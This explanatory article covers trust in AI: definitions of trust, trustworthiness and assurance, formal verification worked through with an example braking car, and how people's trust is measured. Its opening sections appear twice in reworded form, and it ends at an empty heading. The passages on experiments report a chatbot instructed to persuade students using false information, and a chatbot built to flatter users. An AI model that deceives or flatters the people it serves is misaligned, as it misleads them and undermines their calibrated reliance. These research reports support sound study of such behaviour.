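# Trusted AI: how trust is defined, proved, enforced at run time and measured

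## What do trust, trustworthiness and assurance mean for an AI system?

Trusted AI is the study of what would justify relying on an artificial intelligence system when its failure could hurt someone. Two research communities supply most of its vocabulary. Psychologists and human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since the 1970s why operators rely on some automatic systems and switch others off. Computer scientists wanted to define a dependable system's behavior precisely enough that someone could check it. Their most demanding check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property.

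Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm them. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that reliance. Assurance is justified confidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use, held by the people who must authorise the system. Any of the three can exist without the other two, and much confusion in the field comes from using one word for all of them.

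An example helps to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and assurance. A car has a forward-facing camera. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote) estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each image. A conventional program, the controller, applies the brakes when that estimate falls below a threshold. The driver may or may not be watching the road.

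### Trust as an attitude

Most work on automation starts from the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Lee and See deliberately chose the word "attitude" over rival definitions. In 1995 the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and other writers had equated it with the act of relying. Lee and See relate these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.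 An operator may trust an autopilot but not engage it, because there is no time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A driver may rely on automatic braking only because the car has no switch to turn it off. The difference between an attitude and a willingness matters little for most purposes here, but anyone who treats reliance as proof of trust will misjudge both the operator and the driver. Researchers therefore often use questionnaires to ask people directly about trust.

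Lee and See describe cases of both too much and too little trust. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Researchers call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a capable system "disuse".

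The remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness in the task at hand. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if a large drop in performance produces only a slight drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system. A driver who trusts the car to brake equally well for lorries in daylight and cyclists at dusk might have about the right level of trust on average, but trust it too little with the lorries and too much with the cyclists.

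### Trust that a contract will hold

A person can believe that a machine "will help" without specifying what they expect of it. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust between people and AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts the system to keep a particular commitment, and that nobody can discuss this trust usefully until the commitment is explicit. Their definitions refer to a human H, a model M and a contract C.

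- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability. Distrust therefore involves a belief, and differs from having no opinion.

Trust in a model depends on what the contract covers. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. Such a model can still be useful if an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. Knowing this doesn't change the model's overall accuracy, but it lets a loan officer tell which answers deserve weight. On this account, trusting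 a model to be correct requires access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For the braking car, "stops for stationary vehicles in daylight" and "stops for anything in the road" are different contracts, and the same network might satisfy one but not the other.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine changing the model's ability to keep the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change too. In their example, trust based on a polished interface fails this test. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated, but making the model worse would not change the interface.

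People can trust a system that is not trustworthy. The braking car's dashboard draws a crisp outline around every pedestrian, and the driver is impressed enough to start reading messages while driving in traffic. But the network overestimates distances when the sun is low. The driver's trust comes from the outlines, so it would persist even if the network got worse. For the same reason, it would be unwarranted even if the network were excellent and never let the driver down.

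*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust does not imply appropriate trust, since a person's beliefs about a system may have no connection with what it can do. This is why the contract needs the causal test as well. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as an observer's subjective estimate of how likely a model is to succeed on a contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. The score is closer to assurance than to trustworthiness as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because two observers with different evidence would give the same unchanged car different scores.

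Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the system reasons and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust arises from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses, and amounts to trust in the method of evaluation that produced the record. The driver of the braking car is unlikely to have intrinsic trust, because a layperson can't interpret the network's numbers. The driver therefore depends on somebody else having examined the car properly.

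### Trustworthiness that includes the user, and assurance

Who that somebody is, and what they need, is the subject of Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
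2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. Its intended users dependably use it correctly.

The third condition is the unusual one. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it occasionally needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom, because people are very bad at this. He also cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice.

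This condition complicates the reverse case, trustworthiness without trust. Suppose the braking car's network is accurate and its controller correct, but the car often brakes for obstacles the driver has not yet noticed. He takes these for false alarms and switches the function off after a week. By the definition of Jacovi and colleagues, the car is trustworthy to its contract but the driver does not trust it, which is a case of disuse. By Tate's definition, if most drivers do the same, the car is *not* trustworthy until someone changes the warnings or the training. Both usages are valid, so a claim that a system "is trustworthy" is incomplete until it is clear whether the system includes the user, whom mathematical proofs usually leave out.

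Tate defines assurance as the relevant authorities having enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. The level of confidence required depends on whose trust the decision needs and on the risks and benefits, and the available evidence must support that level. Tate compares the present state of AI to early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it could bear, so a bridge could be sound without anyone knowing it.

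Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use (a safety case is an assurance case about safety). Different audiences need different arguments. A regulator of self-driving cars may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer does, and the public may respond to things that neither would count as evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about the redesigned aircraft.

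Tate argues against the idea, popular with executives and consultants, that developers should "build trust in" to AI systems. He says there is no single thing called trust to build. A military commander needs assurance before deploying a system, an operator needs to rely on it to the right degree, and the public needs to believe that its use is acceptable. Each of these depends on what people believe and experience, which changes over time and partly for reasons outside the product. Advocates usually propose transparency as the way to build trust, but the explanation that helps an operator is not generally the one that satisfies a regulator. He concludes that design and testing cannot deliver trust by themselves, and that experiments with real users are also needed.

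"Building in trust" could be defended as loose talk for building a trustworthy system, and Tate concedes that this is its meaning in one of the approaches he criticises. He also accepts that design choices shape how people and machines work together, and that later changes to training or interfaces often cannot repair a bad design. I think few would dispute his remaining, narrower claim that designers influence trust but do not determine it.

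## What do trust, trustworthiness and assurance mean for an AI system?

Trusted AI is the study of what would justify relying on an AI system when its failure could hurt someone. Most of its vocabulary comes from two research communities. Psychologists and human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since the 1970s why operators rely on some automatic systems and switch others off. Computer scientists wanted to describe a dependable system's behavior precisely enough for someone to check it. Their most demanding method of checking is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property.

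Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm them. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that reliance. Assurance is justified confidence, held by the people who must authorise a system, that it is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Any of these can exist without the others, and using one word for all three causes much confusion in the field.

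An example helps to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and assurance. A car has a forward-facing camera. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote) estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each image. A conventional program, the controller, applies the brakes when the estimated distance falls below a threshold. The driver may or may not be watching the road.

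### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people rely on machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and other writers had identified it with the resulting state of risk. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not engage it, because there is no time or because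 engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A driver may rely on automatic braking only because it can't be turned off. The difference between an attitude and a willingness matters little for most purposes, but anyone who treats reliance as proof of trust will misjudge both the operator and the driver. Researchers therefore often use questionnaires to ask people directly about their trust.

Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Researchers call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a capable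 system "disuse".

The remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness in the task at hand. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a large drop in performance produces only a slight drop in trust, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system. A driver who trusts the braking car equally for lorries in daylight and cyclists at dusk might have about the right level of trust on average, but too much in one situation and too little in the other.

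### Trust that a contract will hold

An attitude that the machine "will help" doesn't specify what the person expects of it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) argues that all trust between people and AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts the system to keep a particular commitment. It adds that nobody can usefully discuss this trust until the commitment is explicit. Its definitions use a human H, a model M and a contract C.

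- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability. Distrust therefore involves a belief, and differs from having no opinion.

The exact terms of the contract matter. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. Such a model can still be useful if an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors. For example, if a loan officer learns that a credit-scoring model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others, the officer can tell which answers deserve weight, even though overall accuracy is unchanged. On this account, trusting a model to be correct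 requires access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For the braking car, "stops for stationary vehicles in daylight" and "stops for anything in the road" are different contracts, and the same network might meet one but not the other.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine changing the model's ability to keep the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change too. They give the example of a polished interface. Large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but making the model worse would leave the interface, and any trust based on it, unchanged.

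The braking car can illustrate trust without trustworthiness. Its dashboard draws a sharp outline around every pedestrian, which impresses the driver so much that he starts reading messages while driving in traffic. But the network overestimates distances when the sun is low. The driver's trust is based on the outlines, so it wouldn't change if the network got worse. For the same reason, his trust would be unwarranted even if the network were so good that he was never disappointed.

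*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust does not directly imply appropriate trust, since a person's beliefs about a system may be unrelated to what it can do. This is why the contract needs the causal test beside it. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as an observer's subjective estimate of how likely a model is to succeed on a contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Despite its name, the score is closer to assurance than to trustworthiness, because two observers with different evidence would score the same unchanged car differently.

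Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the system reasons and finds that the reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning, as a patient might believe a doctor who cites respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it rests on observed behaviour, such as a long history of correct diagnoses, and it is then trust in the method used to evaluate that behaviour. The driver of the braking car is unlikely to have intrinsic trust, because a layperson can't interpret the network's numbers. The driver therefore depends on somebody else having examined the car properly.

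### Trustworthiness that includes the user, and assurance

Who that somebody is, and what they need, concerns Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
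2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. Its intended users dependably use it correctly.

The condition about users is the unusual one. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom, because people are very bad at that task. He also cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice.

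This complicates the reverse case, trustworthiness without trust. Suppose the braking car's network is accurate and its controller correct. It often brakes for obstacles the driver has not yet noticed, and the driver takes these for false alarms and switches the function off after a week. By the definition of Jacovi and colleagues, the car is trustworthy to its contract but the driver does not trust it, which is a case of disuse. By Tate's definition, if most drivers do the same, the car is not trustworthy until someone changes the warnings or the training. Both usages are valid, but a claim that a system "is trustworthy" is incomplete until it is clear whether the user counts as part of the system, and mathematical proofs usually leave the user out.

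Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on who is deciding and on the risks and benefits. Tate compares the present state of AI to early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it could bear, so a bridge might have been strong enough without anyone being able to show it.

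Engineers usually set out the grounds for assurance in an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use (a safety case is an assurance case for safety). Different audiences need different arguments. A regulator of self-driving cars may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer, and the public may respond to things that neither would consider. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. The passenger list was irrelevant to regulators but may well have reassured travellers.

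Tate makes these points to oppose the idea, popular with executives and consultants, that developers should "build in" trust. He argues that there is no single thing called trust to build. A military commander needs assurance before deploying a system, an operator needs to rely on it to the right degree, and the public needs to believe that its use is acceptable. Each of these depends on what people believe and experience, which changes over time and partly for reasons outside the product. Advocates usually propose transparency as the way to build trust, but the explanation that helps an operator generally won't be the one that satisfies a regulator. Unlike durability in a garment, trust therefore cannot be built in through design and testing alone. Someone also has to experiment with real users.

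A defender of the phrase "building in trust" could say that it loosely means building a trustworthy system, and Tate concedes that one of the approaches he criticises means exactly this. He also accepts that design choices shape how people and machines work together, and that later changes to training or interfaces generally cannot repair a bad design. His remaining claim, that designers influence trust but do not fully determine it, is narrower and hard to dispute.

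### From trustworthy computing to a list of properties

Computer scientists largely asked what a trustworthy system would have to do, rather than studying attitudes. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces this effort to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the US National Academies. The National Science Foundation began funding research programmes on trusted computing in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". The memo drew on an internal paper that named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as the pillars of trustworthy computing.

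Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that after two decades of this work, "trustworthy" had come to mean six overlapping properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. AI adds at least seven more. The table applies each to the braking car and gives the nearest heading in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework.

| Property in Wing's list | What it would mean for the braking car | Nearest NIST heading |
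|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It brakes when it should | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | It harms nobody, including by stopping dead in front of a lorry | Safe |
| Security | An attacker cannot easily seize the brakes or fool the camera | Secure and resilient |
| Privacy | The street footage does not expose passers-by | Privacy-enhanced |
| Availability | The function works whenever the car is moving | Secure and resilient |
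| Usability | An ordinary driver can operate it | None of its own |
| Accuracy | Distance estimates hold up on roads absent from the training images | Valid and reliable |
| Robustness | A smudge on the lens barely changes the estimate | Valid and reliable |
| Fairness | The network detects pedestrians equally well whatever their skin colour | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Accountability | Someone answers for a failure to brake | Accountable and transparent |
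| Transparency | An outside investigator can see how an estimate came about | Accountable and transparent |
| Interpretability | The maker can explain a braking decision in terms a driver understands | Explainable and interpretable |
| Ethics | The maker gathered the footage, and uses the results, ethically | None of its own |

These properties can conflict. Wing notes that a developer may have to give up some accuracy for a fairer model, and that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. It also leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising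 it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Until the revision appears, the January 2023 version is the one to cite.

*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term much more briefly, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition is still current, although the British catalogue entry for the document lists it as under review. The words "in a verifiable way" in effect make part of assurance a requirement for trustworthiness. For Jacovi and colleagues, a car that always keeps its contract is trustworthy even if no one could ever show that it does, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is not, because its good behaviour has to be open to checking.

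### What a proof claims

Formal verification takes a single property from such a list, writes it as an exact statement, and establishes whether the statement holds in every case. Tests examine cases one at a time, and for a system with an enormous or infinite number of possible states no one can finish. Wing writes the basic claim as

M ⊨ P

where M is the system, or more exactly a mathematical description of it, P is the property, and the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". M might be a program with several parts running at once and P the property that they never all end up waiting for one another. Most systems also interact with something, so the claim usually includes an environment E, the assumptions about the world in which the system operates:

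E, M ⊨ P

In words, the system M has the property P in any environment that fits E. For software that runs a printer, E would describe the operating system. For a self-driving car, Wing's E contains traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

The braking car can serve as an example, with invented numbers. M is a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) whose controller reads the distance estimate ten times a second and immediately brakes fully if the estimate is 30 metres or less. E is the assumption that the obstacle stands still, that the road allows the car to slow by 8 metres per second every second, that the estimate is always within 3 metres of the true distance, and that the car is more than 25 metres from the obstacle at the first reading. P is the property that the car stops before reaching the obstacle.

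From that speed the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and it travels 2 metres between readings. If a reading is above 30 metres, the controller does not brake, but the true distance must be more than 27 metres, so more than 25 metres remain at the next reading. The same reasoning applies at each later reading, so the car has room to stop whenever braking begins. The controller will eventually brake, because no estimate can exceed 30 metres once the true distance is 27 metres or less. This proof covers every possible sequence of errors the network could make within the 3-metre bound, which no number of test drives could do.

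Suppose the designer forgets the network's error and sets the threshold at 27 metres. P fails, and a verifier can return a counterexample, a specific run that violates P. In one such run, the network overestimates the distance by 3 metres throughout. When the car is 24.4 metres from the obstacle, the estimate is 27.4 metres, so the car does not brake. It brakes at the next reading, 22.4 metres out, and hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. Wing stresses the value of counterexamples, since they give the engineer something definite to repair.

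In practice, a verifier often gives no answer. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property it is asked about. A program could be sound but worthless by always replying "unknown", or complete but dangerous by always replying "proved". Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they simplify the arithmetic cautiously. If one of them rounded the 2 metres between readings up to 3, it would require a threshold of 31 metres and fail to prove the 30-metre car safe, although the car is safe. Failure to prove a property with such a verifier is therefore not evidence of a fault.

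A sound proof can still rest on a bad assumption. On a wet road the same car might slow by only 5 metres per second every second and need 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres out, it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h, yet the proof contains no error because it never covered wet roads. The property can also be wrong. As written, P allows the car to brake violently for a shadow, and a car that never moved would satisfy it. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the proof-checking software, the specification, the model of the hardware and the assumptions. Wing notes that the verifier has to take E and P as correct, and that engineers may find during the work that they need to change E, P or M.

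There are also properties that nobody knows how to specify formally. Wing gives transparency and ethics as examples and concludes that verification of AI will reach only as far as people can formalise what they want. The later journal version of *Trustworthy AI* suggests that legal and social rules might provide a context for posing formal questions about these properties. In both versions, formal methods are one approach among several. This fits Tate's scheme well because a proof is evidence within an assurance case, and someone still has to argue that its assumptions hold when the system is in use.

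For the braking car, engineers can make that argument for tyre grip and controller timing by measuring them. It is harder to make for the 3-metre bound on the network's error, which the whole proof depends on. To prove that bound, someone would first have to define mathematically which of all possible camera images show an obstacle at a given distance. Wing proposes adding the data to the claim as a separate term with its own assumptions.

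## How is people's trust in an AI system measured?

A researcher can measure how much the driver trusts the braking car by asking him, watching what he does, or recording signals from his body. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sorted the methods used in published experiments into these three groups: self-report, behavioural and physiological.

### Questionnaires

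Most studies of trust in automation use questionnaires. Jian and colleagues published a widely used one in 2000. Each of its 12 questions covers one proposed component of trust, such as familiarity or honesty, and researchers combine the answers into a single score. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), an experiment on trust and acceptance, used this questionnaire because it suits any automatic system, whereas most others fit one narrow domain.

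*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for US military testers, divides the later scales into two groups. Single-factor scales give one number and suit a tester who only needs to know whether someone trusts the system. Multi-factor scales break trust into parts to show why someone does or doesn't trust the system. The parts usually include the system's competence, its adherence to rules and values the person cares about, and whether it serves the person's own goal. To question operators during a task, a tester needs a short scale, such as the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), because long ones interrupt the work and tire people. Before and after the task, the tester has time to use a longer scale, which gives statistically stronger results.

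Razin and Alexander cite a review by Razin and Feigh that counts more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers. These surveys vary widely in reliability (whether a survey gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Counts depend on what a reviewer includes, and the review by Kohn and colleagues covers only 16 self-report approaches, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many surveys also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about what the person intends to do. Two experiments that both report "trust" of 5 out of 7 may therefore have measured different things.

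### Behaviour and bodily signals

Behavioural measures record what people do with the system. Researchers count how often a user follows its advice, hands it a task, or changes an answer after the system gives a different one. They also time how long the user takes to decide. For the braking car, they could record whether the driver leaves automatic braking switched on and how often he brakes before the car does.

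*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* argues for these measures on practical grounds. Questionnaires intrude too much on real work, and physiological measures usually need special hardware, but a computer can log decisions as people make them. However, people's reliance on a system does not prove that they trust it.

Physiological measures include skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation, and interprets the drop as a sign of less mental effort and emotional arousal. But an empty road also lowers a driver's arousal, so low skin conductance is weak evidence of trust unless the researcher knows what else was happening.

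The families of measures agree only in part. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust ratings and reliance generally correlate positively, but the strength of the correlation varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one experiment in which ratings correlated strongly with behaviour and two in which they diverged. In one of those two, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox" for the result. Razin and Alexander mention experiments in simulated emergencies in which people followed a robot they neither trusted nor thought competent. They recommend combining methods, because a survey reveals only what people are aware of.

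### Scoring reliance against the right answer

None of these measures tells a researcher whether trust is calibrated. For that, someone has to know which of the system's answers were right.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 decisions and is right in 80 of them. Anna follows its advice in 76 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the other 20, so she accepts 95% of the good advice but rejects only 30% of the bad. Each decision has two options, so she chooses correctly whenever she rejects bad advice. She therefore gets 76 + 6 = 82 decisions right, only two more than the AI would alone. The table compares her with three other invented users.

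| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 | 14 | 95% | 30% | 82 |
| Ben | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 74 |
| Clara | 80 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 90 |
| Dan | 60 | 2 | 75% | 90% | 78 |

Anna, Ben and Clara each follow the AI 90 times, and all three might give it 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, so neither a count of reliance nor a questionnaire would distinguish them. Yet Ben, who follows nine recommendations in ten whatever their quality, does worse than the AI alone, and Clara does much better. They differ in how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice. The gap is 25 percentage points for Anna, zero for Ben and 50 for Clara.

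Which user is safest also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, Anna's mistakes do 14 × 10 + 4 = 144 units of harm, Clara's do 100, and Dan's do 2 × 10 + 20 = 40, although Dan decides fewer cases correctly than either of them. Dan would probably give the lowest trust score of the four. A high score shows that someone is inclined to rely on the system, but it doesn't show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

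For this reason, Razin and Alexander warn testers against maximising trust. They note that vendors have an incentive to maximise it, since customers with well-calibrated trust may buy less.

### Does reported trust predict good reliance?

In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment published in January 2026, participants judged claims with the help of an AI system that gave verdicts, explanations and underlying evidence. Their trust ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Trust ratings therefore predicted how much people relied on the system, but not necessarily whether they relied on it when it was right. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had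 to check what it claimed". The lower use of evidence is a concern because the evidence could have exposed the system's mistakes.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later paper with the same figures, calls the same ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The change illustrates that questionnaires are not strictly tied to one definition of what they measure.

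*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration more directly in four preregistered experiments (the hypotheses and analysis plans were published beforehand). Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the researchers made the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

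In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those whose chatbot had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. This time, 90% of those whose chatbot had always been right adopted its answer, as did 89% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong.

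Their questionnaire answers did differ. On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot was incorrect, students in the second experiment gave an average of 3.0 to the reliable chatbot and 4.0 to the unreliable one. The students had some sense that the unreliable chatbot made mistakes, but followed it as often as the reliable one. Jones and colleagues suggest that this awareness was too weak to affect behaviour. They also note that students filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they may have based their ratings on how often they had gone along with the chatbot.

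Scored the same way as Anna, these students did badly. On the fifth question of the first experiment, which they had felt unsure about, they adopted the chatbot's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. In their first conversation, about a question they felt confident on, students in the two experiments gave in to 84% of true claims and 57% of false ones. Students could partly judge the advice when they knew something about the subject, but without feedback they did not learn how much to trust the chatbot.

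Feedback showing that a chatbot has been right can also lead people to trust it when it is wrong. The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and confidently, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback and held full conversations, 67% gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

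These percentages shouldn't be taken as rates for everyday use. The students in all three experiments came from one university's psychology pool, and the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was instructed to persuade them as effectively as possible, with false information if necessary. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. The comparison between groups is more informative, because the effect of feedback held when the third experiment assigned feedback at random.

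Warning people about a chatbot seems to change their ratings of it more than their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real dispute from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, designed to flatter them and take their side. Labels that explained this tendency or its effects reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. These reductions were small, and the labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on either kind of trust.

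### From measurement to test guidance

The US defence department has a practical reason to care about calibration. Razin and Alexander describe how the Patriot air-defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in Iraq in 2003 but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but didn't because their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question unusual reports. Several other factors contributed, including tests with far fewer and less varied friendly aircraft than flew in the war.

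In 2023 the US Department of Defense and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that its purpose is to help the armed forces evaluate the trustworthiness of military AI. The centre works on methods for producing assurance evidence and on measures of whether operators' trust is calibrated.

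CaTE's main guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, appeared in April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes, it covers the development, testing and evaluation of lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and emphasises both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Companion guides cover designing human-machine teams and planning tests of how people and AI work together. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) advises developers on promoting trustworthiness while they select and prepare training data.

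Razin and Alexander, whose paper is separate from CaTE's work, give more specific advice to the same kind of tester:

- Build recording equipment into the system, so that testers can see both how it performs and how people use it.
- Never run an operational test without the operators, and give them enough time with the system for their trust to develop.
- Combine a validated survey with behavioural measures.
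- Test again after the system or its use changes, since an update can leave old trust unjustified.

For the braking car, this would mean having ordinary drivers use it in good light and in low sun, and comparing how closely they watch the road in each. If the network performs worse in low sun but the drivers' attention does not change, their trust is poorly calibrated, whatever they write on the questionnaire. The maker would have to repeat the test after a software update.

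### Does a proof change anyone's trust?

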